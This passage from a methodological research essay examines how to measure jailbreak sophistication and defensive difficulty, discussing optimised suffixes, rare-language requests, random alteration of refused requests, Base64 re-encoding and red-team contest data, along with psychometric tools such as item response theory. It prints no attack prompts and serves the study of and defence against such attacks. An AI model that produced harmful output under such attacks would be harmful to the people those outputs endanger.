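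An average works best when its components rise and fall together. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found a correlation of −0.56 between models' estimated abilities on two safety benchmarks, so averaging them would cancel out part of what each measures. Nobody seems to have measured how the three difficulties of jailbreaks correlate, but the suffix and rare-language attacks suggest that how hard a jailbreak is to invent can differ sharply from how hard it is to defend against.

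An average can also hide a critical failure, whatever its weights. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a short proof. With five equally weighted components, a system that scores 1 on four of them and 0 on the critical one averages 0.8, which beats a system that scores 0.7 on all five. The paper concludes that a composite score may be used to rank systems that have all met the essential requirements, but should not be used to decide whether they meet them.

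Timm and colleagues' results show how a total can hide differences between domains. Their expert-built attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more, and random search found more universal jailbreaks overall for Grok 4.5. Someone worried mainly about biological weapons would miss the improvement in biology if they looked only at the random-search total.

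Profiles have drawbacks too. They can rank two attacks only if one is at least as difficult as the other on every component, and no pair of attacks in the table meets that condition. They also let authors emphasise whichever score suits their argument, for instance when gzip and perplexity show opposite trends.

Some recent proposals try to combine separate scores with a single total. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) reports eight dimensions separately and allows a weighted total only if the evaluators declare the weights before scoring and justify them for the intended use. It also has vetoes, such as giving the lowest safety band to any system that takes unsafe actions in at least 20% of cases, whatever its other safety results. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for the governance of robots and similar systems, publishes a total alongside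 its component scores and suggests recalculating the ranking with different weights to check whether the order depends on them.

The ranking in the table fails that test, so a general index of sophistication would mostly reflect its author's priorities. A profile is better for research, as long as the researchers say in advance which component their claim concerns. An index is easier to justify for a single decision, such as the order in which one developer fixes its reported jailbreaks. That developer knows its target and traffic, and can weight the components according to what it is trying to prevent.

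## Where the views part, and a study that could decide between them

A profile of scores is useful only if each score measures the difficulty it is named after. Nobody has tested this properly for adversarial prompts, and researchers disagree about what a test would find.

### Three disagreements

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can tell from a finished prompt how hard it was to invent. Creo and colleagues infer limits on attackers' ingenuity from the wording of messages, but *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?* found almost no relation between a prompt's length and the number of queries used to produce it. People who trust text measures should change their minds if no such measure predicts logged effort better than a word count does, and sceptics should change theirs if one does so on a fresh set of attacks.

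Researchers also disagree about whether difficulty is a property of an attack alone or of an attack and its target together. Templates took the fewest resources of any attack on all nine models that Ehghaghi and colleagues compared, but Chang and colleagues found that the best template usually changed when a model was pretrained again. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) also supports treating attack and target together. Giving a model a role to play changed one success rate of 14% by between −10 and +50 percentage points, and the effects of the same personality trait varied widely across models and attacks. One number per attack would be enough if attacks kept nearly the same order on every target in a large table, but not if they often swapped places by more than chance would explain.

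Machine-optimised suffixes and requests in rare languages are counterexamples to another common assumption, that ingenious attacks are harder to stop. *Escaping Alignment* describes a further counterexample, an attack that altered refused requests at random thousands of times. This takes no ingenuity, yet at least 357 of 400 requests eventually worked on two small models, even under strict judging. A provider could block that attack by limiting attempts, so the example is weaker than it looks. Across a hundred or more attacks, a clear positive correlation between logged effort and the difficulty of the easiest fix would support the assumption, while a correlation near zero would refute it.

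### Collecting attacks with their history

One study could address all three disputes if it recorded how each attack was developed. Researchers could recruit several hundred people with varied experience and have them attack frozen open-weight models behind fixed filters. They would log every draft, query, program run and dollar spent, and ask participants to note time spent thinking away from the keyboard. Most goals could be harmless stand-ins, such as getting a model to reveal a secret word. Researchers would use a smaller set of harmful requests, kept under tight security, to test whether the results carry over.

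The researchers would score every successful attack on every candidate measure, from word count and perplexity to queries, hours and transfer. To measure difficulty of defence, they would train the same small filter separately on each attack and count the examples it needed to bring the success rate of unseen variants below 5%, with a fixed limit on wrongly refused requests. A new group of attackers, who had seen none of these results, would then search for attacks on the same targets.

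### Requirements to set in advance

Before collecting any data, the researchers should publish the criteria a score for difficulty of invention must meet. Otherwise they could try twenty scores and find a reason to prefer whichever came out best.

A sophistication score should barely change when someone pads, paraphrases or re-encodes an attack. Base64, for example, turns every three characters into four and removes the spaces, so a 300-character prompt becomes a single 400-character word, although the idea behind it is the same. Re-encoding can also create a new attack, so the test should include only versions that work about as well as the original. A reasonable limit for the average change would be a tenth of the standard deviation of scores across attacks.

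Scores based on success have to meet this requirement too. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) point out that one attack's success rate varies substantially with settings such as the template and the number of conversation rounds. Papers that report only the best setting don't show how typical that result is. A transfer score should therefore average over many settings. Logged hours already meet the requirement, because rewriting a prompt doesn't change the hours already logged for it.

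The score should also rank expert work above novice work, and checking this requires a way to identify experts. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), applicants described themselves as new to jailbreaking, part-time hobbyists or full-time bug-bounty hunters. Results on other tasks are firmer evidence of expertise than self-description. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analysed a ten-day contest with 11 challenges. Of the 124 teams that solved at least ten challenges, 73 solved the hardest, compared with 1 of the other 93 active teams. This slightly exaggerates the gap, because the hardest challenge counts towards the ten.

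An expert who breaks an easy target may type exactly what a novice would. A fair study would therefore compare attacks that novices found with attacks that experts found on targets novices had tried and failed to break. The number of hours spent on an attack might fail as a measure of sophistication, because an expert may need two hours for something that would take a novice a week.

Finally, the score should predict how long new attackers take to find the same idea. They may well break the target in some other way first, so they should keep searching until their time runs out. Coders who don't know the scores would decide which successes use the original idea. Talokar and colleagues used a form of survival analysis that suits this problem. Adapted to hours of searching, it is

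$$h_g(t \mid x) = h_g^0(t)\,e^{\beta x}$$

where $h_g(t \mid x)$ is the rate at which searches that have failed up to hour $t$ succeed, $g$ is a particular combination of target and request, and $x$ is the attack's score. Every combination has its own baseline rate, $h_g^0$, so a score can't do well merely because some requests are easier than others.

If $\beta$ is −0.5 and $x$ is in standard deviations, attackers would find an attack at $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61, times the rate of one that scores one standard deviation lower. A text measure should pass only if its $\beta$ stays clearly negative after controlling for word count.

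### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

A score can correlate with effort and still mostly measure something else. Campbell and Fiske designed a check for this, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. They treated every test as a "trait-method unit" because its scores reflect both the trait being measured and the method used to measure it. To separate the two, researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and put all the correlations in one table.

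One of their examples comes from a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The two sets of ratings correlated mainly because both came from classmates.

The matrix below does the same for 200 jailbreaks, with invented numbers. It covers two traits, effort and length, each scored once from the text and once from the session log. The text measure that is supposed to reflect effort is compressed size.

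| Invented correlations | Compressed size | Word count | Logged hours | Keystrokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed size (effort, text) | – | | | |
| Word count (length, text) | 0.92 | – | | |
| Logged hours (effort, log) | 0.20 | 0.20 | – | |
| Keystrokes (length, log) | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.35 | – |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

- Two measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero. Compressed size and hours correlate at 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.06 to 0.33, so compression barely passes.
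- That correlation should be higher than those between different traits measured by different methods. Compression fails, because its correlation with keystrokes is 0.78.
- It should also be higher than those between different traits measured by the same method. Compression fails again, because its correlation with word count is 0.92.
- The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods are used. Checking this properly takes at least three traits.

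In this example, compressed size is another measure of length. Word count predicts hours as well as compressed size does, and among prompts of equal length the correlation between compressed size and hours falls to about 0.04.

A defender of compression could argue that its correlation with effort is low because hours are a noisy record of effort. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, make the general point that the original method mixes real relationships with measurement error and has no formal significance tests. They recommend using several indicators for each trait and estimating the correlations between the underlying traits. For effort, the indicators could be hours, queries and discarded drafts. But suppose two independent timings of the same attack correlate at only 0.5. Correcting for that noise would raise compression's correlation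 with effort from 0.20 to 0.28 (0.20/√0.5), which is still far below 0.78.

Recent work on language models suggests that the stricter requirements matter in practice. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied the first three requirements to personality scores for simulated users. Different methods agreed significantly about the same trait in 99% of 360 tests, but only 68% met all three requirements, so checking agreement alone would have missed nearly all of the failures.

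*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes treating paraphrase and translation as methods in such a matrix. For jailbreaks, the matrix would then test the first requirement for a valid score. The perplexity of an attack should correlate more strongly with the perplexity of its paraphrase than with the length of either version.

However, the matrix cannot show which trait the scores measure. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023), which recommends the matrix for automatic scores of text quality, warns that it only helps establish whether underlying traits exist and how many there are. Five scores could agree perfectly because they all reflect an attacker's typing speed. Researchers would still need to time new attackers to show that a score reflects how hard a prompt is to invent.

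### Item response theory

To decide whether difficulty belongs to the attack or the pair, researchers need a table with attacks as rows, targets as columns and success rates in the cells. The Rasch model can estimate the attacks' strength and the targets' resistance from such a table. It is the one-parameter form of item response theory, a family of methods from educational testing, and *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) applies it to a physics test. With attacks as pupils and target models as questions, its formula is

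$$P_{im} = \frac{e^{a_i - r_m}}{1 + e^{a_i - r_m}}$$

where $P_{im}$ is the probability that attack $i$ succeeds on model $m$, $a_i$ is the attack's strength and $r_m$ is the model's resistance. When the two are equal, the attack succeeds half the time. An attack with a strength of 1 against a resistance of 0 succeeds with probability $e/(1+e)$, or 73%.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 73% | 27% |
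| Attack B | 50% | 12% |

An analyst works backwards from the percentages to the strengths and resistances. The log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, on models X and Y are about 1 and −1 for attack A, and 0 and −2 for attack B. A is therefore stronger than B by 1 on both models, and Y is more resistant than X by 2 against both attacks. If X's resistance is set to 0, A's strength is 1, B's strength is 0, and Y's resistance is 2. With hundreds of noisy cells, the analyst uses a program to find the values that make the observed successes and failures most probable.

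If attack B had succeeded on Y half the time, it would have been weaker than A on X and stronger on Y. Giving each attack a single strength could not reproduce that table. The study could hold out a fifth of the cells and compare how well two models predict them, one with a single strength per attack and one that also includes terms for particular pairings. If the extra terms hardly improved the predictions, the view that difficulty belongs to the attack would gain considerable support.

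Strength is still only a candidate score for invention, because a copied prompt is as strong as the original.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* provides some evidence for the pair view. It fitted eight safety benchmarks with responses from up to 192 models, treating the models as pupils and the prompts as questions. Statistical tests rejected the one-parameter model on all eight. The two-parameter model that fitted better gives each prompt a discrimination $d$, which sets how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones:

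$$P(\text{safe response}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability and $b$ is the prompt's difficulty. Suppose two prompts both have difficulty 0 but have discriminations of 2 and 0.5. A model with ability 1 responds safely to the first prompt 88% of the time and to the second 62% of the time. A model with ability −1 does so 12% and 38% of the time. Which prompt is harder to resist therefore depends on the model. Discriminations varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark, so such reversals may be common, although most of the prompts were ordinary benchmark questions, not jailbreaks.

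Followers of Rasch would reply that when data don't fit the model, researchers should revise the test and keep the model. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* takes this position, because only a good fit allows comparisons that don't depend on which questions the pupils were given. But the richer model seems the better choice for security, because a developer can't drop an attack that doesn't fit the model the way a teacher can drop a question.

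### The closest existing work

The nearest thing to the proposed study is a model of repeated sampling that Marco Biroli published in September 2026 in *Escaping Alignment*. The attack makes $N$ random alterations of a refused request and collects $M$ answers to each. Biroli borrows the idea of a barrier from physics. Each answer to a given alteration is harmful with probability

$$p = \min\left(1,\; e^{-\alpha - \eta/T}\right)$$

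where $\alpha$ is the request's basic barrier, $\eta$ is an extra barrier that differs from one alteration to the next, and $T$ is the temperature. Averaging $p$ over alterations gives the request an effective barrier, $E = -\log \bar p$. On the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, the average barrier was 4.4. A request with that barrier yields to $e^{-4.4}$, or 1.2%, of attempts, so it takes about 81 attempts on average.

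Five numbers describe all the requests for one model: the average and spread of both the basic barrier and the susceptibility to alterations, and the correlation between the two. Biroli fitted them to at most 100 alterations per request and predicted the share of requests that would survive up to 10,000 alterations. On two Qwen models, the predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for a rival method.

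The fit also includes requests for which no attempt succeeded, treating them as unfinished searches. Dropping them would have lowered the average barrier for Llama 3.1 8B from 2.75 to 2.05, roughly halving the estimated number of attempts for a typical request.

This model would give the deciding study a baseline for brute force. If a disguise works half the time on a request with a barrier of 4.4, it reduces the average search from 81 attempts to 2. That reduction measures how much the disguise helps an attacker, but not how long it took to devise.

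The model covers only independent random alterations, so it excludes searches that learn from their failures, such as suffix search and rewriting. Its barriers also depend on the judge. Two judges flagged 4.4% and 0.3% of the same answers as harmful, although the predictions held up under both. Biroli chose the amount of random noise separately for each language model, aiming for a typical success rate of 1% to 5%, so differences between the language models' barriers may partly reflect that choice.

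*HoF-Bench* (2026) applies a model much like Rasch's to software security, treating scanners as pupils and known software flaws as questions. It concludes that its four tries for each scanner and flaw were too few to estimate more than one kind of strength. The model fit considerably better when it allowed results to vary more than they would if the tries were independent. A study of jailbreaks should therefore repeat each pairing many more times and not assume that the repeats are independent.

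### Doubts about borrowing a school test

Educational testers usually have thousands of pupils, while AI researchers often have only tens or hundreds of models, many of them related. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, note that querying the same model again does not add an independent respondent. In their simulations, halving the uncertainty about a question took about four times as many respondents. They also found that models derived from Mistral had a distinct response pattern. Ten fine-tuned versions of one model would therefore add much less to a table of attacks than ten unrelated models.

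Small samples make the two-parameter model unstable. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* split its models into two halves and picked the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, those prompts kept 28% of their discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. Adding assumptions that rule out extreme values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. The deciding study would have far fewer than 192 targets, so its estimates would probably be less stable.

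Researchers also disagree about what the estimates mean. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates if the questions they fail differ in discrimination. Similarly, two attacks that each break six of twelve targets could get different strength estimates. That may be right if some targets are more informative than others, but it depends on accepting the statistical model's definition of strength. Researchers should also report the raw success counts.

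### Practical obstacles

Existing logs rarely record effort in a usable form, and measured time depends heavily on when the clock starts. In the contest that Bozdemir and colleagues analysed, the median time to a team's first success was 13.6 hours measured from the start of the contest, but 0.32 hours measured from when the team first opened a challenge.

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, studied 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges. They timed each success from the person's first submission, including all breaks. Times measured this way can be very long. *AIRTBench* (2025) gives a human average of 2,440 hours for one challenge, which is more than 100 days around the clock and can hardly all be working time. On an easier challenge, people averaged 41.6 hours and AI models took between 0.4 and 1.4 minutes. A new study should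 time people and AI agents separately, because a score that predicts one group's times may not predict the other's.

Attackers also choose their own tools. Mulla and colleagues found that attackers who used automation solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. But only about one in twenty used automation, and they may already have been more skilled. Assigning tools at random would separate the effect of automation from that of skill.

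Published attacks are a selected sample, which could distort the relationship between how hard attacks are to invent and how hard they are to stop. Suppose that half of all attacks are hard to invent, half are hard to stop, and the two properties are unrelated. Of 100 attacks, 25 would be easy to invent and easy to stop, and probably nobody would write a paper about those. Among the other 75, only half of the attacks that are hard to invent would be hard to stop, while all of the ones that are easy to invent would be. The literature would show a negative relationship that doesn't exist. This kind of selection could partly explain the contrast between optimised suffixes and rare languages, so the study should include every successful attack, even the uninteresting ones.

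*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that outsiders need results for individual questions to check whether a test works as intended. For jailbreaks, a full release would be risky because it would include the attacks. The researchers could instead publish each attack's scores, hours and success rates, and leave its text with a trusted institute that would calculate new measures on request. Adaptive testing, which chooses each prompt based on earlier results, could also reduce the number of attacks that later users need. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) cut the number of prompts about a hundredfold on safety benchmarks whose prompts varied widely in discrimination.

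Commercial models may change during the study. Some of the models behind Mulla and colleagues' challenges changed during the 400 days their data cover, so people who attempted the same challenge months apart may have faced different targets. Ulurmak and Kurban call for long-term comparisons on locked versions and for researchers to set limits on attempts in advance. Open-weight models are easy to lock, but they lack the monitoring and account suspensions that protect commercial systems. To study a commercial system, the researchers would need its provider to keep a frozen copy that includes the safeguards. Otherwise, they could rerun the same twenty reference attacks every week and discard any timings that span a sudden change in the results.
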